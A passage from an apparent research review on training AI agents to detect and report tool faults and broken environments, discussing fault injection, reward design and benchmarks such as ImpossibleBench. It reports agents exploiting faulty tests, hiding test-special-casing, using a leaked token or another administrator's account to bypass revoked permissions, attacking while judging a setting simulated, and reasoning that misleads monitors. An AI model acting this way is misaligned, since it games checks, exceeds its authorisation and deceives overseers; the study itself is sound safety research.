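Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's exercises, with rates of 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. They were also more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, and in the replays, models that suspected this generally didn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising tests.

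### Whether artificial faults teach suspicion

Fault injection during training could make this problem worse. Suppose that 30 per cent of tool results are faulty in training but only 1 per cent are in real use. An agent that initially thought training and real use equally likely would, after seeing one fault, put the probability of training at 97 per cent (30/31). It would have learned to notice the mismatch, but also to treat it as a sign that its environment isn't real. Careless deletions never destroyed anybody's work in training, so the agent may be just as careless when it meets a fault on a real server.

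Making artificial faults more realistic reduces this risk. If training ended with faults in 2 per cent of results, the same calculation would give 67 per cent instead of 97. The faults should also resemble those in real systems, such as a laboratory machine that discards a badly formatted command without reporting an error. But realism gets harder to achieve as models improve. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replays because the model suspected a simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

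Developers can also build training cases from records of real incidents, much as AISI built its replays. Anthropic has published the full PyPI transcript for others to study. But serious incidents are too rare to provide much training data. Anthropic found only the four incidents in a search of about 481 million transcripts. Ordinary faults, such as failed writes and outdated pages, are far more common and would be a better source. Another drawback of published incidents is that a later model may have read about them in training and recognise the scenario.

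A more direct remedy is to reward the same conduct whether or not the agent suspects a test. Let R(*a*) be the reward for action *a*, and suppose it is the same in environments that look real and in those that look simulated. If the agent thinks a simulation has probability *q*, its expected reward is

*q*R(*a*) + (1 − *q*)R(*a*) = R(*a*).

The probability *q* drops out, so the agent gains nothing by deciding that its surroundings are fake. This only works if the scoring procedure penalises harm to a simulated stranger as heavily as harm to a real one. The training also has to include cases with signs of both simulation and reality. Anthropic acknowledges that before these incidents it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had such mixed signs and no solution within its permitted scope.

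How well such training works is still uncertain, partly because the causes of the biased reasoning are disputed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish the task, but they had no access to details of the training. Anthropic, which had access, found no single cause. It saw biased reasoning in some reinforcement learning runs, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which is some evidence against the idea that the rewards encouraged it. Adding more environments designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a test that Anthropic had kept separate from training.

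The reward should depend on what the agent does, not on whether it mentions a simulation. Penalising the mention could teach an agent to hide its suspicion while still acting on it. Written suspicion is useful to researchers. AISI knew to treat GPT-6 Astra's results with caution only because the model had written down its doubts. But it can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation in which nobody could be harmed.

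## Training agents to predict and check effects

The recordings that agents learn from contain few failed actions, so developers need other ways to give agents practice with failure. Some alter recordings of successful runs so that an action appears to have failed. Others break the agent's tools on purpose, let the agent learn from the results of its own actions, or have a stronger model write examples of recovering from failure. The methods differ in what they reward, and hardly any include a command that reports success but does nothing.

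### Predicting the next screen

VeriGUI, the phone agent with unequal penalties for its two kinds of wrong verdict, has to predict what each action will do before it sees the result. Zhang and colleagues built it because phone agents often repeat an action that isn't working. They cite a benchmark in which 72.3 per cent of all failures came from agents repeating such actions until they ran out of time.

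At every step the model writes four things:

- *Thinking.* It compares the screen with what it expected, recalls the task and locates its next target.
- *Verification.* It gives a verdict on the previous action, either SUCCESS or NO_CHANGE.
- *Action.* It issues a command, such as a tap at certain coordinates.
- *Expected effect.* It predicts in a sentence how the screen will change.

At each step, the model judges whether its last action worked by checking the current screenshot against the effect it predicted in the previous step. It receives only that screenshot and a text history, so it can't compare two images and relies mainly on its written prediction to know what the screen should look like.

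In one of the paper's cases, an agent taps "Add to Cart" in a shopping app at (540, 2100) and predicts a confirmation, but the tap lands just outside the button. At the next step, the product page is still there. The model identifies the missing confirmation, outputs the verdict NO_CHANGE, and suggests that its coordinates missed the edge of the button. It then taps at (540, 2080), and the item goes into the cart. A baseline agent tapped the original spot ten times and failed the task.

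### Making failures out of successes

Zhang and colleagues started from about 15,000 recorded phone tasks in which the actions had worked. To simulate a failure, they paired the screen from before an action with a history in which the agent had just acted, so the action appeared to have had no effect. This avoids running real phones during training, but it assumes that failed actions leave the screen unchanged.

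GPT-4o generated the failed actions. In 30 per cent of them the coordinates were slightly off, and 25 per cent were the wrong type of action, such as a long press instead of a tap. The rest were taps on the wrong element (20 per cent), waits when the app needed input (15 per cent) and taps on an empty part of the screen (10 per cent). For each action, GPT-4o also wrote the false expectation and the reasoning that leads to the right verdict and a correction.

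The model first learned to imitate these answers, mixed with ordinary successful steps. Reinforcement learning then used the same frozen situations. The model wrote an answer, and software scored it without carrying out the action:

*R* = *R*_act + 0.5 *R*_eff + 0.5 *R*_ver

*R*_act is +1 if the action matches the correct one from the recording and −1 if it doesn't. *R*_eff measures how close the expected effect is in meaning to a reference description by GPT-4o, and is zero if the action is wrong. *R*_ver is the reward for the verdict, whose values imply the one-third threshold for reporting failure derived earlier. If a good prediction scores 0.9 for similarity, the possible answers after the missed tap earn the following:

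| Answer after the missed tap | *R*_act | *R*_eff | *R*_ver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO_CHANGE, then taps the button | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.95 |
| SUCCESS, then taps the button | 1 | 0.9 | −2 | 0.45 |
| NO_CHANGE, then taps elsewhere | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.50 |
| SUCCESS, then taps elsewhere | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2.00 |

Honest verdicts increase the reward, but correct actions increase it more. An agent that denies the failure but happens to tap the right button therefore gets a higher reward than one that notices the failure but taps the wrong place.

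The effect term is also less demanding than it sounds, because it compares the prediction with GPT-4o's description of what a correct action would do. No action runs, so there is no real outcome to use instead. This term therefore trains the model to describe success, and the model learns to recognise failure only from the verdicts.

### How much of the recovery is noticing

To test recovery, Zhang and colleagues made more unchanged screens in the same way, using recordings held out of training. They counted an agent as recovered if its next action was correct. VeriGUI's larger version recovered in 52.5 per cent of cases and its smaller version in 51.1 per cent, both higher than any other model they tested. The table also shows how often each model repeated the failed action and how often it chose the right action on ordinary steps.

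| Model | Recovered | Repeated the failed action | Right action on ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGUI-7B | 52.5% | 15.6% | 51.1% |
| VeriGUI-3B | 51.1% | 24.3% | 46.6% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 45.5% | 13.4% | 47.7% |
| UI-S1-7B | 43.6% | 20.5% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.0% | 15.0% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (base of VeriGUI-3B) | 35.0% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base of VeriGUI-7B) | 34.1% | 23.5% | 42.8% |
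| GPT-5.1 | 21.9% | 11.0% | 23.1% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 10.7% | 43.3% | 35.5% |

For seven of the nine models, the first and last columns differ by about five points or less. This is because the test shows the screen from before the failed action, and the correct response is whatever was already correct on that screen. A model that ignored the claimed action would recover about as often as it gets ordinary steps right. GPT-5.1 repeated failed actions least often but recovered in only 21.9 per cent of cases, probably because it often taps the wrong place even when nothing has gone wrong. So VeriGUI's 51.1 per cent doesn't show what share of failures it notices.

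The comparison between training stages is better evidence. When the smaller model trained only on successful steps, it improved on ordinary steps (from 31.2 to 42.6 per cent) but got worse at recovery (from 35.0 to 29.7 per cent), apparently because it had learned to treat the history as accurate. Adding failures to the training data raised recovery to 45.5 per cent, as described earlier, with no gain on ordinary steps, so better aim can't explain the improvement.

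Reinforcement learning then added 5.6 points of recovery, but it also added 4.9 points of ordinary accuracy, so much of this second gain in recovery may come from choosing actions better rather than checking their effects better. With the action reward alone, recovery stayed at 44.9 per cent. Adding the verdict reward raised it to 48.1 per cent, and adding the effect reward as well raised it to 51.1 per cent. Ordinary accuracy rose across the same three setups, from 42.9 to 44.2 to 46.6 per cent. Learning to predict effects seems to help a model choose actions, whether or not it also helps the model check them.

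Zhang and colleagues also tested both versions of VeriGUI on live software, with no artificial faults. The larger version completed 59.7 per cent of the browser tasks in MiniWoB++ and 25.1 per cent of the phone tasks in AndroidWorld, compared with 47.0 and 14.9 per cent for its base model. The smaller version completed 35.6 and 12.6 per cent, up from 21.2 and 6.1. They interpret these gains as evidence of a general habit of self-checking, since live apps fail in more varied ways than the training data covers. That may be right, but VeriGUI also had far more training on phone apps than its base models. The live results don't include the right comparison, a version trained only on successful steps.

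VeriGUI's assumption that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged limits what the model can learn. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes actions that open the wrong page, finish halfway or crash the app. The model has only two verdicts, so it must label a wrong page NO_CHANGE even though the screen changed. If the screen showed "Saved" when the server had stored nothing, it would match the expected effect, and nothing would prompt the model to check further.

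In VeriGUI's artificial failure cases, the claimed action is always a mistake by the agent, so repeating it is always wrong. On a real phone, a correct tap can fail because the app is still loading, and the agent should then wait or tap again. An agent trained with VeriGUI might instead look for an error it never made.

### Mistakes that change the screen

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Reflection*, create failures that do change the screen. They keep the recording unchanged and have a language model rewrite the goal. For example, a recording might show someone opening the Wi-Fi settings. If the model changes the goal to opening the Bluetooth settings, the same tap becomes a mistake, and the recording already contains a real screenshot of the result. The agent learns to recognise the error and either go back or continue from the wrong page. If it goes back, they assume that the earlier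 screen returns, and add another example in which the agent sums up what went wrong and tries something else. They also insert actions that do nothing, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page.

Before this stage, the model practises smaller skills. In one exercise, it is given two consecutive screenshots and judges whether the action between them achieved a stated purpose. In some examples the action did achieve it, so a model that always answers that the action failed does badly. In another exercise, the model chooses the action that would undo a step.

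The last stage uses emulated phones with 215 task templates in 11 apps. When a run fails, software keeps the correct steps before the error, then generates a better action for the step that went wrong and a reflection for the step after it. Because the agent made these errors itself, they should resemble the errors it will make in use more closely than errors invented by another model would.

Agents can get some of the benefit without training. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined 223 failed runs of a desktop agent that used a separate step to judge each action. Wrong judgments caused 61 of the failures. In 43 of those, the model misidentified what had changed on the screen, and in the other 18 it identified the change correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

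Their remedy separates describing what changed from judging whether the action worked. A program first marks every region where the pixels differ. The model is then given the location of the agent's click, but not its purpose, and describes each change, discarding irrelevant ones such as a clock moving on. It is given the purpose only when it is time to judge the action. Across four models, this raised task success by an average of 5.94 percentage points on one benchmark and 4.95 on another, and made tasks take about 13 to 16 per cent longer.

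Ma and colleagues hide the purpose from the model so that it won't bias what the model sees. In VeriGUI, by contrast, the agent reads its own prediction before it looks at the screen. The prediction gives the agent something definite to check, but it might also lead the agent to read an ambiguous screen as success. A natural next step would be to compare the two approaches directly.

### Recoveries written by a stronger model

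In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to handle failures when calling tools through APIs. They cut off recorded runs at the first failure and had GPT-5 write a continuation in which the agent diagnoses the problem, then retries, switches tools or gives up with an explanation. This produced more than 50,000 training runs, about 80 per cent of which contained a failure. They then trained the model to imitate these runs, with extra weight on the corrective steps.

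When a call by the trained agent fails, software searches a bank of more than 55 example failures for the most similar error and gives the agent the matching recovery.

With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the base model, the recovery rate rose from 23.75 per cent to 89.86 per cent (89.68 in the results table, 89.86 in the abstract). False claims of success fell from 71 per cent of failures to about 17 per cent. Training accounts for only part of the improvement, since the trained agent recovered from 61.4 per cent of failures without the example bank. A baseline in which a second model checked each call and the agent chose from a prepared list of recoveries did better, at 76.34 per cent.

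The faults were mostly obvious ones. The published catalogue consists of refused logins, missing pages, overloaded servers, timeouts and similar errors, along with output too malformed for a program to read. Vuddanti and colleagues mention silent failures and partial results among the faults they could inject, but report no separate figures for them. The example bank would be little use against silent failures because it matches error messages, which silent failures don't produce.

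GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, using guidelines that listed the expected recoveries. An agent that had learned GPT-5's style of recovery may therefore have had an advantage it would lose with real tools.

### Rewarding an honest admission

When recovery isn't possible, an agent has to say so. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the reasoning version of GPT-5 to do this by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the agent could not remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the agent's tools, made them return error codes, or removed something essential from the user's request.

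The card compares how often GPT-5 and the earlier model o3 gave deceptive answers, meaning answers that misrepresented the model's reasoning or what it had done:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |

These improvements are large, but the tests closely resemble the training. On AbstentionBench, an outside set of questions that a model should decline to answer, GPT-5 declined 53 per cent of the time and o3 44 per cent. This smaller gain suggests that the effect of the training carries over only partly to less familiar cases. The two models also differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from the card how much of any improvement came from this training.

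Disabled tools and error codes are easy to notice, so GPT-5 learned to be honest about problems it could already see. If an agent unknowingly adds up only half the rows of a table and reports the result as the total, a reward for admitting failure doesn't help it find the missing rows. The reward also gives the agent an incentive to give up early, which is one of several ways to game rewards of this kind.

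OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) repeats the checks for deception on a sample of real conversations. OpenAI replaced the last reply in each conversation with one from the new model, and concluded that a very significant increase in misaligned behaviour was unlikely. This tests how the new model reports on work an earlier model did, but not whether the new model would have checked that work while doing it.

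The same card also describes training in which agents had to undo their own changes after long runs and leave alone the changes a simulated user had made along the way. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 does this much better than earlier models. To succeed, an agent has to know which differences from the starting state it caused, rather than assume it caused them all.

### Learning what actions do

An agent can also learn about effects without any reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, a different group from VeriGUI's, started from expert demonstrations. At each step, the model proposed several actions that the expert had not taken. They carried these out and recorded what the agent saw next, including error messages and unexpected pages. They then trained the model to predict those results by minimising

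*L* = −Σ log *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*),

where *s* is what the agent sees before the action *a*, and *s*′ is what it sees afterwards. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to what actually happened. Afterwards, the model trained on the expert's actions as usual.

In a second method, the model received the results of the expert's action and of its own alternative, and generated an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then learned to produce the explanation together with the expert's action.

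Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight environments and for all three small models. The gains from prediction ranged from 0.9 to 18.4 percentage points. The largest was in a simulated online shop, where a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 41.8 to 60.2 per cent. In the same shop, an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 47.3 to 58.2 per cent when it learned from explanations based on real results, but fell to 25.0 per cent when the explanations were written without them.

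*Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) adapts the prediction method to work without expert demonstrations. It has the model attempt each task four times and takes training examples from the best attempt. This is cheaper than collecting demonstrations, but keeping only the best attempt probably discards many of the failed actions that would be most useful for learning to notice mismatches.

This gives the model what it would need to compare a prediction with a result while it works, but doesn't train it to do so. The surprise of an observation *o* after a command *c*, given the history *h*, is −ln *p*(*o* | *h*, *c*), and an unusually high value could prompt the agent to check the result again.

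The Gemini CLI incident shows that good predictions only help an agent that also looks somewhere the effect should be visible. Suppose a model gives a 99 per cent probability to *mkdir* returning an exit code of zero. If the command fails silently and returns zero, the surprise is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, the same as if it had worked. Suppose the agent then lists the destination and is equally confident that it will find the new folder. If the folder is missing, the surprise is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6.

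Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that a web form can appear to have gone through without showing whether each field was correct. Their *s*′ is what the agent sees, so a model can learn to predict it perfectly without learning anything about changes that never appear on the page.

### Rewarding the final state

Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, base the reward on the environment itself. They built 544 simulated environments and 1,697 tasks that take 69 tool calls on average. For each task, they ran a reference solution and recorded the difference between the starting state and the final state. That difference is the target, and the agent may reach it by any route. Its main reward is

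*R* = *M* / (*N* + *U*),

where *N* is the number of required changes, *M* is the number the agent got right, and *U* is a penalty for changes that nobody asked for, weighted by their size.

This formula suits silent faults well, although Fei and colleagues did not use it for them. Suppose a task requires two new bookings, each a record with two fields, and the environment silently discards the first. An agent that believes the success message ends with one booking and earns 1/2. An agent that resends both requests without checking ends with both bookings and a duplicate of the second, so it earns 2/(2 + 2), which is also 1/2. An agent that checks and resends only the missing booking earns 1, so the formula rewards checking even though it has no term for it.

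Their "Recovery" runs for supervised training come closest to such faults. In these runs, software interferes partway through a task. It might overwrite a change the agent has already made or remove something the next step depends on. The agent has to repair the damage and finish the task. This is the only method here that deliberately has something else undo the agent's work.

The measured benefit was small. Adding these runs to the rest of the training data raised the average score on a customer service benchmark from 84.93 to 85.33 per cent, but lowered accuracy on a shopping benchmark from 43.33 to 42.50 per cent. Neither benchmark includes injected faults, so the agent may have learned a skill that the tests didn't measure.

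Two details of the training could make the agent less vigilant. For each task, Fei and colleagues kept only the most efficient successful run, which has the same drawback as the shortest-run rule in the planted-solution experiments. A small part of the reward is also for format, which requires the agent to end its last message with "Task Completed" whether or not the task is complete.

Their worked example of a recovery is more worrying. The agent has to remove an amenity from a hotel's listing and then restore it. Without notifying the agent, the software removes administrator rights from the account the agent is using, and the tool rejects the request. The agent tries a moderator's account, which is also rejected, and then finds another administrator's account that works. The final state is correct, so the run became an example to imitate.

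In a real company, a lost permission may well be deliberate, and borrowing a colleague's account would be a serious breach. PALADIN's catalogue recommends the opposite for a refused permission, which is to stop and report it without retrying. Fei and colleagues themselves caution that reaching the right state doesn't establish that an action was authorised. A state-based reward needs another rule to teach an agent which obstacles it may work around.

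### Continuing past the end of the task

All these methods stop when the task ends, but some effects only show up later. In the Kubernetes case, the canary with the bad image would have caused trouble at the next release, long after both agents had reported success.

A 2026 proposal would continue training runs beyond that point. If an agent got around a restriction to finish its task, the run might then show someone discovering this, investigators reconstructing what happened, and the developer withdrawing the agent's permissions. Often nothing much would happen, and the continuations should reflect that. The agent would be scored on how accurately it forecasts what comes next, so merely sounding worried would not raise its score.

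The proposal is based on the idea that agents may know the consequences of an action but ignore them when they act. Training that always ends when the agent succeeds could encourage this. Repeated practice at predicting what happens after an action might lead agents to consider consequences while they are still choosing what to do.

This idea is untested, and the AISI replays give some reason to doubt it. Mythos 5 could say that its attack would harm a real person and still continue it, so better forecasts may not change what an agent does. They could also help a deceptive agent avoid discovery. The idea seems more promising for ordinary mistakes, where the agent would have acted differently if it had considered the delayed effect.

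### What each method teaches

| Method | What training encourages | Mismatches the agent meets |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGUI | Correct actions, correct verdicts and plausible predictions | Its own ineffective actions, with an unchanged screen |
| GUI-Reflection | Recognising and correcting a mistake | Its own wrong or ineffective actions |
| PALADIN | Imitating a written recovery | Mostly explicit tool errors |
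| GPT-5's training | Admitting that a task is impossible | Disabled tools, error codes and missing inputs |
| Early experience | Predicting what the agent will see next | Whatever its own alternative actions cause |
| StateForge | Reaching the required state with no other changes | Overwritten work and lost prerequisites |

The clearest gap is the lack of training on writes that a tool reports as done and then discards. VeriGUI comes close, since its history lists as done an action that had no effect, but the screenshot always shows the actual state. None of the methods clearly trains agents on false reports of failure or altered transcripts either.

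There is little evidence on how well trained agents handle unseen faults. Vuddanti and colleagues report that PALADIN recovers well from errors outside its example bank, but their recovery rates for the four models are the same as those in their main results. Two separate tests are unlikely to produce identical figures, so this is weak evidence that the skill generalises. VeriGUI's live tests must have included some unfamiliar failures, but the scores don't separate recovery from general skill. StateForge's tests had no injected faults.

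After training on ordinary tool-use tasks, the early experience models attempted versions with missing functions, missing arguments or very long inputs. Prediction training raised the three models' success rates from 5.3 to 8.9 per cent, from 7.6 to 12.9 per cent and from 6.7 to 7.6 per cent. The gains are encouraging, but the agents still failed most of these tasks, and a missing function is easier to notice than a wrong result. A more direct test would train agents on unchanged screens and explicit errors, then measure how often they notice discarded writes. It would also include enough runs without faults to measure false alarms.

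## Reporting a broken environment or exploiting it

An agent that notices a fault still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that tells whether a number is prime, and one of the tests expects the answer "not prime" for 7. The agent has three options:

- *Report it.* The agent tells the user that the test is wrong, and why.
- *Work around it.* The agent reaches the user's goal by another route that the user would accept.
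- *Exploit it.* The agent uses the fault to get credit without doing what the credit is for. Here it could add a line that returns "not prime" for 7, and every test would pass.

An agent can also combine reporting with either of the others. If it adds the line for 7 and says so, the user can remove the line, but the task still passes automatic scoring.

### Three hard cases

In real software, a test that contradicts its specification may be the better guide to what users need. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace outdated option names in a database program. An altered test required the outdated name to take priority when both the old and new names were present. The agent wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. A model monitoring for cheating accepted this explanation, which programmers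 often give for good reasons. The code still counts as an exploit because the agent's instructions put the specification before the tests.

Editing the test can be acceptable too. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a pilot in which a small Qwen model worked on code with contradictory tests. The pilot's first prompt did not forbid changing the tests, and in nine of 12 runs the model edited the faulty test, declared the task done and disclosed the edit. A label based only on the model's actions classed all nine runs as false claims of completion, although they look more like openly reported repairs.

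Whether an agent should use a leaked solution depends on the purpose of the task. If a user wants a bug fixed, copying a fix already in the folder is a reasonable workaround, provided the agent says where it came from. But copying defeats the purpose of a task meant to measure the agent's ability. The planted-solution experiments left their purpose ambiguous, since some of their prompts told agents to investigate every file.

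OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a less ambiguous test. OpenAI took very hard problems from a capture-the-flag benchmark and planted a second flag in a separate service outside the assigned target, which an agent could get only by breaking into that service. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the service in 55.4 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 per cent of runs. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the task was intentionally impossible, so its restraint may partly reflect suspicion that it was being tested.

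In the third case, the system allowed access that it should have denied. In a simulation of coding work at OpenAI, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a service's secret token in its settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. A request to debug notifications doesn't authorise an agent to act as another service. The agent should have reported the exposed token and asked before using it.

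Sometimes the system does block an action, and the agent suspects that the block is a bug. The agent usually can't tell from an "access denied" message whether somebody intended the restriction, so the safe course is to report it and leave it in place. In OpenAI's tests that began just after an action was blocked in this way, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64 per cent of runs and Astra did so in 19 per cent.

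### Tests that no honest solution can pass

ImpossibleBench measures how often agents exploit a broken environment, without anyone having to judge each run separately. Zhong and colleagues took tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short programming problems, and had a language model alter the tests. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value, and in the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different results from the same input. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so any run that passes must have broken the instructions, and the pass rate serves as the cheating rate.

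GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent of the conflicting tasks, and o3 passed 49 per cent. GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while the OpenAI models used a wider range of tricks. For example, GPT-5 once created a type of value that counted as equal to any text it was compared with, so two contradictory tests both passed.

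On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, a prompt instructing GPT-5 to stop and explain any flawed test cut its cheating rate from 92 to 1 per cent. With the same prompt, o3 still cheated on 33 per cent of the tasks. On SWE-bench, a strict prompt of this kind reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent.

Giving agents a way to stop worked much better there. In the standard setup, the harness returned each failed submission to the agent for another attempt. Zhong and colleagues added an option to submit the text "flag_for_human_intervention", which ended the run at once. On the conflicting tasks, this cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The strict prompt had already asked the agents to stop, so the improvement probably came from giving them an action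 that let them do it.

### Newer models

Ghosh ran three of Anthropic's 5.5 models on the LiveCodeBench version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 43 per cent of one-off tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5.6 per cent and Haiku 5.5 passed 3.3 per cent. They always did this by writing code that treated the faulty test's input as a special case. None of them passed a conflicting task, where two tests contradict each other and this method can't satisfy both.

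The agents were much more likely to disclose a special case when asked for a report than to volunteer it. When Ghosh asked for a final report after the task, the agents named the special case in all 55 reports on exploited tests. Before that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cases. The request asked for "anything they should know", which invites disclosure, but making such a request takes almost no effort.

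Adding one sentence to the prompt also reduced exploitation. On the same 60 one-off tasks, Sonnet exploited the test 22 times with the basic prompt, six times with "This session is recorded" added, and once with an instruction not to special-case tests. Its success on the original tasks barely changed.

Adding a sentence to the instructions can also increase cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and a rule against cheating it. With an empty team record, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 4 of 68 cases. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, it cheated in 30 of 68. When the record also showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, it nearly always cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

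One agent's report can reduce cheating by the others. In teams where a member had cheated, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. The message helped far less after the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82 per cent of agents in that condition still cheated.

Other results suggest that the problem persists but varies a lot in frequency. On impossible coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview had an exploit rate of 37.5 per cent with no special prompt and 20 per cent with a prompt against exploiting, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45 and 37.5 per cent. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten kinds of task including mathematics and office work, finds that cheating is common among frontier agents.

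### When reports earn a reward

During training, developers could reward agents for reporting faults, much as OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't complete a task with broken tools. An agent can game such a reward in at least four ways.

The crudest is to flag everything. Suppose a correct solution earns 1, a correct report that a task is impossible earns 1, and a false report costs *f*. Let *p* be the probability that the task is impossible, given what the agent has seen, and *s* its chance of success if the task is possible. Its expected reward is

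- for reporting: *p* − (1 − *p*)*f*
- for trying: (1 − *p*)*s*.

Reporting gives an agent a higher expected reward when *p*/(1 − *p*) > *s* + *f*, where *p* is the probability that the environment is broken, *s* is the agent's chance of success if it is not, and *f* is the penalty for a false report. With no penalty, an agent with a 20 per cent chance of success should report once *p* exceeds 17 per cent, but one with a 90 per cent chance should report only once *p* exceeds 47 per cent. The reward therefore encourages agents to call a task broken only because they find it hard. If *f* is 1, the two thresholds rise to 55 and 66 per cent.

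The penalty needs clean cases that look like the broken ones, and Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) show how to make such pairs in *HERA*. They start with a task that an independent agent has completed in a simulated environment. They then alter the environment so that the same request becomes impossible, and check that no other route to the goal remains. Without that check, an agent that found a legitimate workaround would lose credit because it didn't give up.

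Both versions in a pair have the same request, so an agent can't tell them apart without investigating. An agent that always gives up gets every impossible version right but gets no complete pairs, and neither does an agent that never gives up.

HERA doesn't train the model itself. It uses failures on these pairs to revise the harness, including its prompts, memory and control logic, and to create harder pairs. It adopts a new harness only if neither the abstention score nor the pair score falls on a separate validation set, and at least one rises. That rule would block a harness that merely gave up more often. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 60 new pairs:

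| Harness | Stopped when impossible | Completed when possible | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 61.7% | 68.3% | 48.3% |
| Basic, with an instruction to abstain | 68.3% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| Revised using new pairs based only on the basic harness's failures | 78.3% | 75.0% | 73.3% |
| HERA | 83.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% |

The plain instruction made the agent stop more often, but the agent also abandoned more tasks it could have finished. HERA improved both, but a simpler method got 44 complete pairs right to HERA's 42, so it is unclear on this measure whether continually updating the pairs helps. The finished harness also helped all 19 other models tested, raising the share of complete pairs they got right by an average of 12.5 percentage points.

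An agent can also game the reward by blaming the environment for its own mistake. For example, it might write a faulty function, see a test fail and report the test as broken. Clean cases catch this if the test was sound, but in a broken environment the agent could be right that something is wrong and still name the wrong thing. The report should therefore identify the fault, and the scorer should compare it with a log of the faults the developers injected, much as Chen and colleagues checked the reason for each correct rejection.

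The comparison still needs some judgment. Ghosh's fixed rules, applied to a log that the agents could not edit, recognised only 27 of the 55 exploited tests, while a language model recognised all 55 from the final reports alone. The model's task was easier because the reports were honest. A log of injected faults also omits the environment's accidental faults. In Ghosh's experiment, one of the supposedly sound control tasks had a test that contradicted its own specification. A scorer relying on the log would have counted a correct report of this fault as a false alarm.

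Rewarding checks invites a third trick, running checks that could not fail, like the listing of the source folder in the Gemini CLI incident. Developers can catch this by running the agent's check in both versions of a matched pair and rewarding it only when the results differ. Zhong and colleagues used a similar control when they ran each of their altered SWE-bench tests against the original solution and the unchanged code. They discarded the 8.8 per cent of one-off alterations and 3.4 per cent of conflicting ones that either one passed. It is not yet known whether the method works as a training reward for agents.

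Finally, an agent could cause a fault to earn the reward for reporting it. For example, it might delete a configuration file and then report it missing. If developers log the faults they inject before the run starts, they can check reports against the log and give no credit for faults the agent caused. For faults outside the log, they can repeat the agent's commands in a clean copy and see whether the same fault appears. They need a record of every command, because the final state may not show what happened. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet edited the faulty test so that it would pass, ran it, and restored the original in the next call. Those agents were not trying to earn a reward for reports, and none of these experiments trained a model with such a reward, so it is unknown how often agents would learn to cause faults and report them.

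### Environments that are broken by accident

A scorer that treats every report of an unlogged fault as false works only in environments with almost no accidental faults. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 websites that language models had generated for training web agents. Only 48.6 per cent of the tasks on them were possible to complete. If an agent correctly reported every impossible task, such a scorer would penalise it on more than half of all tasks.

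The sites had an average of 12.4 defects each. Some had broken links or placeholder text, and others had contradictory details about the same item on different pages. Missing buttons or steps were less common but the most likely to make a task impossible. Automatic checks and repairs raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8 per cent, partly by requiring a working sequence of actions for each task, but about one task in 20 is still impossible.

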